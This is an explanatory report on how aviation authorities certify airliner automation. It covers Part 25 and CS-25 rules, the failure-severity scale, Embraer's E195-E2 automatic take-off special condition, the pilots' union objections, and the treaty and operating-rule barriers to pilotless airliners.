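# Certifying autonomous flight control for airliners

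## How airliners are certified today

An aviation authority must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft may carry passengers. When authorities approve a design, they assume that two trained pilots will fly the aircraft, monitor its systems and deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. That assumption would not hold for autonomous flight control, in which a system flies the whole trip and makes the crew's decisions, with no pilot aboard able to take over.

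No authority has certified an autonomous flight control system for an airliner. Authorities have certified automatic landing since the 1960s and, in November 2026, certified automation of the moment at take-off when the nose comes up and the climb begins. None appears to have accepted even an application to certify a large airliner that flies without pilots. The nearest projects involve much smaller aircraft. In 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave official project status to Xwing, which wanted to fly uncrewed cargo aircraft and had fitted its system to a Cessna (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Xwing's Superpilot Becomes FAA's First 'Standard' UAS Certification Project*). New Zealand's regulator has reviewed how Merlin verified its flight-control and automated communication software (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*). US and European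 authorities have approved an emergency system for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a small turboprop, that picks an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands if the pilot is incapacitated (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

Proving that autonomous flight control is safe is as much an obstacle as the technology. *Flying Without Pilots* (Powell, 2026) notes that Airbus and Boeing are already testing automatic taxi, take-off and landing. Boeing's then chief executive, David Calhoun, said that autonomy had a real future in civil aviation but would take time, and that the industry needed "a certification process that we all have faith and believe in" (The New Daily, 2023). The current process depends on the pilots at several points, some of them easy to miss.

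### Who certifies, and what the certificate covers

The FAA certifies aircraft designs in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, and the National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC) in Brazil, where the manufacturer Embraer is based. An approved design receives a type certificate, and each aircraft built to it then gets its own, much simpler certificate. Normally the authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the checking. Other authorities then review that work and issue their own certificates, in a process called validation. Embraer's E195-E2, a twin-engine jet with up to 146 seats, received Brazilian, US and European certificates in 2019 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

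In outline, the manufacturer applies for certification and describes its design. The authority then sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules that the design must meet, including any special conditions (extra requirements for features that the existing rules did not foresee). The two sides agree a plan that pairs each requirement with a way of showing that the design meets it, such as analysis, simulation or flight test. The manufacturer produces the evidence, and the authority decides whether it is enough. Sovero (2026), in *Aircraft Certification*, counted up to eight phases in the American version.

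Under its guidance on cockpit equipment, EASA gives "certification credit" for an evaluation once it has agreed, during planning, that the evaluation will form part of the demonstration of compliance. It also advises manufacturers to expect closer scrutiny of features that are new, complex or closely tied to other systems. An autonomous flight control system would be all three to an extreme degree.

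Changes to a certified design go through the process again. Embraer applied in 2021 to add its automatic take-off system to the E195-E2, and announced ANAC's approval on 30 November 2026. The system acts only during take-off and the initial climb, and part of the five years went on development. The FAA had by then only proposed its criteria, and the Brazilian decision does not authorise the system in the United States, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to work on harmonising how they approve advanced technologies, AVweb reported.

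### Rules, and accepted ways of meeting them

The American rules for large airliners are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Europe's equivalent is CS-25 (Certification Specifications 25). Both have the same basic layout, with subparts on flight performance and handling, structure, design and construction, engines, equipment, operating limits, and electrical wiring. They also share most of their numbering, so paragraph 25.1309 covers system safety in both. In each system, a separate Part 21 governs the certification procedure. EASA's specifications are formally standards, not legislation, and they become binding once EASA includes them in the certification basis for the manufacturer's design.

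Rules in Part 25 are usually short. Paragraph 25.1309, for example, requires the manufacturer to design its systems so that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from a single failure. The authorities publish separate, much longer guidance on how to show compliance. For this rule, the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA may also ask for more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not be enough in a particular case. EASA publishes its equivalent guidance, called Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC), alongside the specification concerned.

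For an autonomous system this division is partly good news. Where a rule still makes sense without a pilot, the applicant can keep the rule and argue for a new means of meeting it. Some rules do not survive that test. Under CS 25.1302, cockpit equipment must behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew and must let the crew intervene, and no new method of compliance will help an aircraft that has no crew. There the authority would have to replace the requirement itself. (The FAA proposed in June 2026 to modernise Part 25 so that fewer projects need special conditions or exemptions, according to the US Department of Transportation, but that proposal concerns transport aircraft in general.)

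### Approving the design and approving the flight

Even after an aircraft's design has a type certificate, an airline needs operational approval from its own authority to use the aircraft in a given way. This approval depends on matters such as crew training, procedures and maintenance.

Automatic landing in Category III conditions, the lowest visibility in which airliners land, requires two approvals. The authority first approves the landing system as part of the aircraft. An airline that wants to use the system in these conditions must then get a further approval and show that its crews and equipment qualify. The FAA has a circular on approving flight guidance systems for the first step and another on approving Category III weather limits for the second.

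Under this separation, EASA also allows a manufacturer showing compliance with CS 25.1302 to assume a qualified crew trained on the equipment. EASA reasons that equipment design, crew training and licensing, and operating procedures each reduce risk, and that safety depends on a balance among them. Without pilots, the design would have to provide much of the safety that training and licensing now ensure. Even a certified pilotless airliner could not operate airline flights until authorities changed their operating rules, which separately require two pilots.

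### The severity scale

To comply with paragraph 25.1309, a manufacturer works out what can go wrong with its systems, grades each failure condition by severity, and shows that the more severe ones are less likely. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, so several different faults can lead to the same one.

| Failure condition | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on flight crew | Allowed probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
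|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable: about 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or conditions that impair efficiency | Remote: about 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) or less | C |
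| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | Crew cannot be relied on to do its tasks accurately or completely | Extremely remote: about 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable: about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |

The probabilities are averages per flight hour. An engineer calculates the chance that the condition arises on a typical flight and divides it by the length of that flight in hours. The probabilities are also approximate, and for the two rarest classes the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of the limit.

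According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion comes from a target of less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. On the assumption that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours over its life. In that time, the expected number of occurrences of any one condition that is exactly at the limit is 0.06. This matches the FAA's description of an extremely improbable condition as one that should not occur in the life of all aircraft of the type. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, though, the expected total would be six. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each failure condition separately, so it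 is not the accident rate that a certified airliner must achieve.

The FAA first attached probabilities to these terms in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement. It still treats a calculation that meets the required probability as some evidence of compliance, which may not be enough. It also instructs designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic.

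The letters in the last column deal with errors made in development, such as software mistakes. Engineers can measure the rate at which a pump wears out, but a software mistake is there from the first day and appears whenever the right inputs arrive, so a rate per hour describes it badly. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple system by testing everything, but the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. The manufacturer may then rely on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous when the possible harm is worse. The grades from A to E come from the industry standards for aircraft systems (ARP 4754) and airborne software (DO-178), both of which the FAA recognises. The table shows the usual pairing.

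The extra work a failure gives the crew helps determine whether it is classed as minor, major or hazardous. On an autonomous aircraft, a fault that today only keeps two pilots busy for fifteen minutes could be catastrophic, because no crew is there to deal with it.

### What the automation does on an ordinary flight

The crew loads the route, weights and winds into the flight management system, which calculates the flight path and speeds. The pilots taxi by hand. For take-off, one of them advances the thrust levers, and the autothrottle, which controls engine power, holds the planned setting. One pilot steers along the runway and raises the nose at a calculated speed while the other watches the instruments and calls out speeds. If something goes wrong early enough in the run, the captain decides whether to stop.

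Soon after lift-off, a pilot engages the autopilot, which follows the programmed route and altitudes, usually until shortly before landing, while the autothrottle holds the speed. The crew talks to controllers, enters the changes they request, plans routes around storms, checks the fuel and keeps an alternate airport in mind in case the destination closes. If the autopilot receives data it cannot reconcile, such as conflicting airspeed readings, it typically disconnects and a pilot takes over.

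Pilots make most landings by hand, but in fog the autopilot can land the aircraft if the runway is suitably equipped. It follows two radio beams from the ground, one for direction and one for the descent path, and uses a radio altimeter to judge when to raise the nose before touchdown. On many types it also keeps the aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. For the lowest visibility the aircraft uses redundant autopilot channels, so that if one fails close to the ground the rest can finish the landing. The crew chooses whether to use automatic landing, monitors it throughout, and can abandon the approach.

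Matt Ebbatson, who directs an aviation course at Swinburne University of Technology, told The New Daily that a "huge amount" of pilots' work is already automated. That is a fair description of the hours spent holding a course and an altitude, but less so of decisions about whether to go, where to go and what to do when the plan fails, which an autonomous system would have to take over.

### Automatic and autonomous

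An automatic function does one defined task by itself while pilots monitor it and can intervene. Embraer's take-off system is automatic in this sense. It engages when the thrust levers reach the take-off position, raises the nose at the right speed, and controls pitch and bank in the initial climb. The pilots keep the aircraft on the runway centreline, with some help from automatic rudder inputs (Charpentreau, 2026, *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*). They still supervise the system and can step in (AVweb, *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*). The press has nevertheless called it autonomous, as in Szondy (2026), *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff*. The distinction matters for certification because ANAC could approve the function with a narrow special condition on rotation speed and leave the rest of the aircraft's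 safety case, including the pilots' role, unchanged.

EASA classifies artificial intelligence on a finer scale, based on the relationship between the system and the person using it. The descriptions below follow the paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September. The examples are not EASA's.

| Level | EASA's description | What it might look like on an airliner |
|---|---|---|
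| 0: non-decisional information automation | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Software that sorts sensor recordings for later study |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | AI supports people in acquiring information, analysing it or deciding | A tool that ranks diversion airports for the crew |
| 2: human-AI cooperation or collaboration | AI takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | A system that starts a diversion while the pilots oversee it |
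| 3: advanced automation | AI operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | A system that diverts and lands with no pilot aboard |

EASA's scale covers only AI-based systems, so it excludes conventional autopilots, however capable. Autonomous flight control that used AI would fall within Level 3, but that level is broader. EASA includes in it operations where a human is present remotely as well as those where no human is present. Guidance for Level 3 is also the least settled. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2, and in June 2026 the agency published for comment a proposed issue that extends it to Level 3.

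### Flying with fewer pilots

Reduced-crew operations fall between two-pilot and pilotless flight and come in two forms. As Dubois described them in *Daily Memo*, extended minimum crew operations allow one pilot to be alone at the controls during cruise, with both pilots at the controls for the rest of the flight. EASA defines single-pilot operations as those in which one pilot is in control from take-off to landing and nobody else is in the cockpit.

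Neither counts as autonomous flight control, since a pilot is still aboard to take over. But they raise a smaller version of the same problem, because a lone pilot can fall ill or fall asleep, and the aircraft must then fly itself for a time. Authorities have been wary even of this. Research for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the cruise-only form is as safe as a normal two-pilot flight. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified under Part 25. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, estimated that this would affect about 1,250 aircraft.

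## Rules written for pilots, and how they can be replaced

The requirement for two pilots on a large airliner comes from the rules for airlines, not from Part 25, which covers the aircraft. An applicant who wants to remove the crew therefore has to deal with both sets of rules and with a treaty.

### What the design rules ask of a crew

Paragraph 25.1523 requires a minimum flight crew "sufficient for safe operation". The manufacturer and the authority set it by considering each crew member's workload, how easily that person can reach and operate the controls, and the kind of operation, such as flight at night or in icing. Appendix D to Part 25 gives the criteria, which list the crew's functions and the factors that make them harder.

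Crews have shrunk under this rule before. Until 1965, American rules required a flight engineer on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds. The FAA then replaced the weight limit with the workload test, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new airliners without an engineer.

The wording does not forbid an applicant from proposing a crew of zero, but the criteria measure a person's workload. Test pilots can fly a new cockpit and show that its crew is not overloaded. With no crew, the workload is zero by definition, so measuring it doesn't show whether the work is getting done. Appendix D also depends on the airline rules, because it counts pilot incapacitation as a factor wherever those rules require at least two pilots. That requirement is part of the reason manufacturers now show that one pilot can land the aircraft after the other collapses.

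Paragraph 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, meaning the autopilot, the autothrust and the displays that guide a pilot's steering. It requires "quick disengagement controls" for each pilot, on both control wheels (or their equivalent) and on the thrust levers. Each pilot must get a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disconnects, and the autopilot must not create a hazard if the crew overrides it by force. A design without a cockpit could not comply with this as written, so its maker would have to ask the regulator for an alternative.

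Paragraph 25.1302 covers only equipment that the crew operates from its normal seats on the flight deck. It would not apply to an aircraft without those seats, although whoever supervised the flight from the ground might still need equipment that behaves predictably and allows intervention. This kind of gap can be easy to miss because, unlike a rule that an applicant cannot meet, it does not force anyone to address the problem. An authority would need to check Part 25 for such gaps before it agreed a certification basis.

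Other paragraphs use the pilot's ability as part of the standard. Under paragraph 25.101, the procedures behind an aircraft's published performance must be ones that "crews of average skill" can carry out consistently. Paragraph 25.143 requires that the aircraft pass smoothly from one flight condition to another without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". These rules guard against an aircraft that is only just controllable. A fast computer might well control an aircraft that an average crew could not. An authority would then have to decide whether to keep the human standard as a margin or write a new one based on what the control system can still do after failures. Part 25 gives no guidance on that choice.

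### What the airline rules ask

Part 121 contains the rules for US scheduled airlines. Under paragraph 121.385, "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots," and the airline must put one of them in command. The paragraph also bars airlines from flying with a smaller crew than the aircraft's flight manual specifies, so the higher of the two figures applies.

Part 91, which applies to nearly all flying in the United States, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. An autonomous airliner would have no one in that role unless the law assigned it to someone on the ground or to the airline itself.

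European operating rules are similar. The EU's air operations regulation requires at least the crew specified in the flight manual, and at least two pilots for all turbojet aeroplanes flying under instrument flight rules or at night, which in practice covers every airliner flight. During cruise, pilots must stay at their stations except for operational duties or physiological needs, and a qualified pilot must always be at the controls. Even reduced-crew operations limited to cruise would break the rule on staying at stations if the second pilot routinely left to sleep for several hours.

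In the United States the two-pilot minimum is a regulation, which the FAA could amend through its ordinary procedure. No law enacted from 2024 to 2026 appears to have written the number into US statute or the EU's basic aviation law. The FAA's power to grant exemptions covers its own regulations, so if Congress wrote the minimum into an Act, only Congress could relax it, unless the Act gave the FAA some discretion. Congress has come closer to legislating in the opposite direction. In 2018 the House passed a bill that included a research programme on cargo aircraft flown by a single pilot with remote and computer assistance, but the final Act left the programme out. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a more recent bill, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, aims to improve type certification for air taxis and similar new aircraft, even where standards for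 them do not yet exist.

A European Commission regulation sets Europe's minimum of two pilots. EASA can propose a change but cannot make it, because the Commission adopts such rules after representatives of the member states vote.

### Special conditions, exemptions and the other tools

Authorities have several ways to deal with a design that rule-makers did not foresee. These methods differ in how much they can change and in who has to agree.

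| Tool | What it can do | What it cannot do | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special condition | Set a requirement for a novel feature of one design | Change the rules for airlines | The certifying authority, in the US normally after public comment |
| Equivalent level of safety finding | Accept a design that misses the letter of a rule and makes up for it in another way | Accept less safety than the rule provides | The certifying authority |
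| Exemption | Release a named manufacturer or airline from a rule | Bind other countries | In the US, the FAA, if it finds the exemption in the public interest |
| New rule | Change the law for everyone | Settle one applicant's case quickly | In the US, the FAA after public comment; in the EU, the Commission for binding rules and EASA for certification specifications |

Special conditions are the usual way to certify automation. The FAA may write one when a design has a "novel or unusual" feature for which the existing airworthiness rules are inadequate or inappropriate, and the condition must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of those rules. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005) for the original Embraer 190 covered its electronic flight controls and a system that automatically manages take-off thrust. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for a smaller Embraer jet covered a system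 that keeps the aircraft from flying at too steep an angle to the airflow, which can stall the wing.

Authorities have been approving automation in airliners in this way for decades, but they have usually relied on the crew as part of the solution. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) for the same smaller jet concern whether pilots know the positions of the control surfaces. With electronic controls, a pilot may not feel that a rudder or elevator is close to the end of its travel, so the FAA normally requires a display or alert so that the crew can act. This would not work for an aircraft without a crew, and the authority would have to specify what the system itself must do.

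A Brazilian case shows that a special condition does not override operating rules. Embraer wanted its E2 jets to be able to depart with a thin layer of frost on top of the wing, caused by cold fuel inside it. ANAC drafted a special condition that let the flight manual allow this, but only where the operating rules also permit it. Some countries forbid airlines to depart with frost on the wing whatever the manual allows, so the permission was useful only to airlines elsewhere. Similarly, a flight manual that gave the minimum crew as zero would not permit airlines to fly without pilots in countries whose operating rules require two.

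An equivalent level of safety finding suits a rule with a clear purpose. The disconnect buttons in paragraph 25.1329 are there to let a pilot disconnect a malfunctioning autopilot, and an applicant could argue that an independent monitor would do this as reliably. It would be much harder to make this argument for replacing the whole crew, because the applicant would first have to establish how much safety two pilots provide.

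An exemption, unlike the other two, can give relief from the airline rules. An airline could petition the FAA for relief from paragraph 121.385, and would have to explain why this served the public and why safety would not suffer. This looks like the shortest legal path to a first pilotless flight within the United States, but it is also the weakest. The FAA can withdraw an exemption, as it did for the single-pilot Cessna Citations, so an airline would be rash to buy a fleet that depends on one. Before the FAA extends an exemption to flights abroad, it checks the relief against international standards, and it warns in its procedural rules that a foreign country may still refuse.

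Authorities tend to write new rules for a feature once they have handled it case by case for long enough. The FAA's June 2026 proposal on Part 25 would do this by "codifying frequently issued exemptions and special conditions", a phrase quoted in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The proposal's main changes concern matters such as cabin interiors and thrust reverser controls, so it would not remove the obstacles described here. Pilotless flight might eventually enter Part 25 in the same way, though. The FAA would write special conditions for the first designs, learn from them, and only then write general rules.

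The FAA can also certify an aircraft outside Part 25. If the aircraft has no airworthiness standards of its own, the agency can treat it as a "special class" and assemble criteria from the existing parts, or write new ones that give equivalent safety. The FAA took this route with electric air taxis that take off vertically, but still needed a separate rule, issued in October 2024, on who could fly them and how. The closest precedent for carrying people without a pilot is in China. Its aviation authority wrote special conditions in 2022 for EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft monitored by ground staff, and issued a type certificate in October 2023. The first certificates for companies to operate it commercially came in March 2025. These aircraft are much smaller than airliners and have much shorter ranges, but in both cases approval to fly passengers was a separate step from approval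 of the design.

### A worked example: Embraer's automatic take-off

The take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2 shows what is needed to replace a single assumption about pilots. Embraer presented it in 2024 as the Embraer Enhanced Takeoff System (E2TS) and now calls it the Auto Takeoff System (EATS).

If a pilot rotates the aircraft (raises its nose for takeoff) too fast or too far, the tail can strike the runway, a particular concern on the E195-E2 because of its long fuselage. Pilots differ slightly in when and how they rotate, so certified performance includes room for that variation. Air Data News explained that the automatic system rotates the aircraft more consistently than a person can, and so uses margins that rules and procedures otherwise reserve for human variation. It adds no thrust and does not change the aircraft's shape.

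The gain matters only where the runway or obstacles limit the aircraft's weight. In 2024, Embraer estimated that it was equivalent to 250 to 500 extra nautical miles of range in some of these cases, including about 350 from London City Airport, whose runway is roughly 1,500 metres long.

#### The old rule and the new condition

Paragraph 25.107 requires manufacturers to allow for pilot error. They must show that, with one engine failed, rotating five knots below the proper speed does not lengthen the take-off distance, measured from the start of the roll to the point where the aircraft is 35 feet up. Early rotation can lengthen it because raising the nose adds drag while the aircraft is still slow and has only one working engine. Other variations expected in service, such as raising the nose too far or setting the trim wrongly, must not cause unsafe flight characteristics or "marked increases"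 in take-off distance. The FAA's flight-test guidance treats an increase of more than 1% as marked.

The five-knot figure reflects a judgement about people, so it has no particular meaning for software. A computer does not get distracted or pull early out of nervousness, but it can act on a slightly wrong airspeed, and it has tolerances of its own. The FAA said it acted because current rules do not account for rotation by "an automatic system, not a human being" (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System*).

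ANAC dealt with this in Resolution 812, dated 21 September 2026. According to Airways Magazine, its special condition requires the manufacturer to calculate the take-off distance with one engine inoperative at the largest deviation in rotation speed that the system should ever produce. The result must not exceed the corresponding distance in the flight manual. The condition also covers take-offs with both engines running and prohibits unsafe flight characteristics.

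The FAA's proposal of 27 October follows the same approach. The engine-out distance must stay within the published figure after allowing for sensor accuracy and system tolerances. With both engines running, the system may not add more than 1% to the take-off distance. Embraer must also show that the system causes no unsafe flight characteristics, even when the aircraft is out of trim.

A few knots matter enough to regulate because an aircraft covers a lot of runway while gaining them. An aircraft moving at 70 metres per second (136 knots) and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared covers about 18 metres while it gains one knot. At half that acceleration, a rough approximation of losing an engine, it covers about 36 metres. These are round numbers, not Embraer's. If the aircraft rotated five knots late with an engine out, it would use some 180 metres more runway before its nose came up,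 though it would recover part of that by climbing away faster. On a take-off distance of 1,500 metres, the FAA's 1% is 15 metres.

#### What the pilots still do

The system cannot taxi to a runway and depart on its own, so Szondy's headline is inaccurate in calling it "fully autonomous". The pilots steer on the ground, decide to go, set the thrust and supervise, using the rotation speed to check that the system raises the nose when it should. The system only raises the nose, which takes seconds, and flies the start of the climb. It controls direction only once the aircraft is airborne.

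Even so, the project ran late. Embraer unveiled the system in 2024 and planned to offer it in the last quarter of 2025. ANAC was still working out the requirements in 2026, and its strategic guidelines for that year listed the system's means of compliance as a task. ANAC staff took part in certification testing, including crosswind tests, AVweb reported. Under Resolution 812, the same requirements could also apply to other aircraft, according to Charpentreau, so the next applicant may have an easier time.

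#### The pilots' union objects

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest union of airline pilots in North America, filed objections to Embraer's automatic takeoff system with the FAA on 27 November, the last day for comments. It mainly argues that the system turns the pilot into "a monitor of an automated maneuver" when the aircraft may need fast, skilled intervention. *Pilots' Union Opposes Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ALPA wants a way for pilots to override the system at once, visual and audible alerts when it malfunctions, and proof that the aircraft meets its performance requirements under both manual and automatic operation. The union also asked how the system would cope with wind shear and with an engine failure.

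These are reasonable questions, and some of them have answers in principle. Paragraph 25.1329 already demands disconnect controls and warnings of autopilots, so a similar requirement here would be nothing exotic. Embraer says that it designed the system to keep working after an engine failure. Wind shear, a sudden change in wind along the flight path, is harder to dismiss, because the reported conditions concentrate on errors in rotation speed, and shear can upset the take-off even if the system rotates at exactly the right moment. (Other Part 25 rules still apply to the aircraft, so a condition on rotation speed need not cover everything.)

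ALPA goes further, asking the FAA and Embraer to show that a safety problem exists and that the system measurably reduces it. The union has a point that Embraer advertises a safety benefit without having supplied data for it in the FAA's notice. But a special condition legally requires equivalent safety, and a manufacturer may introduce a feature simply because it earns money. If authorities adopted ALPA's test, applicants for pilotless airliners would have to prove that removing the crew made flying safer, which is a much higher bar than the current rules set.

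#### Where the approvals stand

By early December 2026 the FAA had taken comments on its proposal but had not issued final conditions. Final conditions would set the standard that Embraer must meet, but Ryan noted that they would not amount to approval for operational use. *Embraer consigue la certificación en Brasil* (Wicho, 2026) reported on 2 December that European authorities still had to finish their tests and reach a decision. A Dutch airline, for instance, could not yet use the system at London City, the airport that Embraer uses to advertise it. Orient Aviation's *Embraer Auto Takeoff System first to receive regulatory approval* (2026) reported that ANAC's president has offered to share the agency's experience with other authorities.

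Embraer had a great advantage that the maker of a pilotless airliner would lack. The old rule already had a numerical goal, the take-off distance in the flight manual, so ANAC could check whether the aircraft still met it with software replacing the pilot's manual control, which changed only the source of error. Most of what pilots do has no such figure to check against. No flight manual states how well a crew must judge whether to divert around a storm or whether a strange smell in the cabin is serious, so an authority writing a special condition for those tasks would have to invent a way to measure performance as well as set the limit.

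### Taking a pilotless airliner abroad

Embraer needs other authorities to validate its take-off system, but its aircraft are allowed to cross borders. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, requires countries to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the requirements behind them meet minimum international standards. Airlines can therefore fly abroad without having their aircraft inspected again at every destination.

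Article 8 of the same treaty bars aircraft from flying without a pilot over a country's territory "without special authorization by that State", and flights must follow the terms of the authorisation. Countries must also ensure that pilotless flights do not endanger other civil aircraft. In 2004 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, endorsed an understanding that Article 8 covers both remotely controlled and fully autonomous aircraft. An aircraft is pilotless if it has no pilot in command on board, so an airliner carrying 200 passengers without one would also fall under Article 8.

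A service from Frankfurt to New York would therefore need special authorisation from every country under its route, typically including the United Kingdom and Canada. Any of them could refuse, or attach terms that the airline could not meet. An EASA type certificate might help persuade them but would not oblige them to agree. Foreign airlines also need separate US approval for their flights, and non-European airlines need separate European approval.

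ICAO has written standards for remotely piloted aircraft, covering matters such as the remote pilot's licence, the radio link to the aircraft and the station from which the pilot controls it. Its main standards on operating these aircraft internationally apply from November 2026. The standards are for aircraft that a person flies from somewhere else. ICAO's manual on the subject excludes autonomous aircraft, in which no pilot can intervene.

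An applicant has a reason to keep a human in the legal structure even if the system makes the decisions, because an aircraft with a licensed remote pilot in command would be much closer to what the standards recognise. Authorities should probably not accept this if the remote pilot is responsible for many flights at once, or can do little when the link fails. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft, and giving the title to somebody who cannot exercise that authority would satisfy the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose.

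The last obstacle is flight over the high seas, where no country can give permission because none has sovereignty. Under Article 12 of the convention, ICAO's own rules of the air apply there, and countries cannot opt out of them as they can at home. Those rules make a pilot in command responsible for the conduct of every flight, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. ICAO has extended them to pilots on the ground, but a fully autonomous airliner would have no pilot in command anywhere. It could not lawfully cross the Atlantic until ICAO's Council amended the rules again, which takes a two-thirds vote.

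## Listing the tasks the system must take over from the crew

Whichever legal route an applicant takes, the authority will need a document that states exactly what the system does and in what conditions. A pilot's training and licence are meant to cover whatever happens on a flight, including events that nobody wrote down. Software has no such general duty, so if the document omits a task, it may not get done during the flight.

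### Automating tasks, not aircraft

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the premise that designers automate specific tasks, not whole aircraft. The agency considers the term "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements or choosing a method of approval. It suggests breaking a large task, such as navigating, into smaller ones until the roles of the automation and the pilot are clear. It then sorts the automation of each task into one of four categories. The examples in the last column are not the FAA's.

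| Category | What the automation does | What the pilot does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task but cannot perform it | Performs the task | Warning that the aircraft may overrun the runway |
| Supervised | Performs the task | Monitors it throughout and can take over | Autopilot in cruise |
| Alternative | Performs the task without supervision, though perhaps not in all conditions | Performs the task when the automation cannot | Cabin pressure control |
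| Autonomous | Performs the task without supervision in all conditions | Has no means of performing it | Computer that meters fuel to an engine |

Airliners already have some autonomous automation. On most modern engines, the pilot sets the thrust and a computer meters the fuel, with no mechanical backup. The FAA's definition requires autonomous automation to respond appropriately in "all possible operational conditions", because nobody can intervene. An engine maker can come close to meeting that requirement, since a limited set of temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds describes nearly everything the computer has to deal with, but nobody has a comparable list for deciding whether to divert.

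On a pilotless airliner, every task belongs in that last category unless someone on the ground can perform it. Approving the tasks one at a time would not be enough. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can itself become a significant risk, and it expects the pilot to understand and manage them together.

### The six functions in Appendix D

The FAA's *Pt. 25, App. D* (2011), which gives the criteria for setting the minimum crew, is the closest thing to an official list of what pilots do. It names six functions, which have not changed since 1965. The table shows how much of each function automation covers and how an authority might check a system that took over the rest.

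| Crew function | Automated now | Still done by the crew | How an authority could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path control | Most of the climb, cruise and descent; landing at equipped runways; raising the nose at take-off on one type | Taxiing, steering on the take-off run, most landings, flying after the autopilot disconnects | Simulation and flight test against numerical limits, with gusts and failures |
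| Collision avoidance | Warnings of terrain and of aircraft with transponders; on some types, the avoiding manoeuvre | Looking out for everything else, including vehicles on the runway | Staged encounters in flight and many more in simulation, counting misses and false alarms |
| Navigation | Following the programmed route | Noticing a false position, planning a way round storms | Jammed and falsified satellite signals, measuring the position error and the time to detect it |
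| Communications | Text messages to and from controllers in some airspace | Most radio calls, unusual requests, talking to the cabin | Recorded and scripted calls with noise, interruptions and corrections, counting wrong actions |
| Operating and monitoring systems | Fault warnings, electronic checklists, some automatic switching to backups | Judging doubtful warnings, most checklist actions, faults with no checklist | Failures injected singly and together on a full ground rig |
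| Command decisions | Very little beyond calculations and advice | Whether to depart, stop, divert, break a rule or evacuate | No accepted measure; expert captains could judge a large set of scenarios |

Some of the automation in the second column is recent or confined to small aircraft. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot operations for EASA, lists automatic emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure and automatic responses to collision warnings among functions already in service. Emergency autoland has reached business jets such as the Phenom 300EV, which Brazilian, US and European authorities had certified by August, according to AIAA's *Embraer's Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Secures FAA, EASA, ANAC Certification* (2026).

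Authorities have been more willing to let new kinds of software advise pilots than control the aircraft. Embraer's runway overrun warning uses neural networks, fixed after training, to calculate in real time whether the aircraft will stop in the space available. ANAC approved it only to warn the pilot, not to move the controls. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) reported that EASA certified the system in July. A pilotless version would have to apply the brakes or abandon the landing itself, so a false alarm that now briefly distracts a pilot would cause an unnecessary manoeuvre near the ground.

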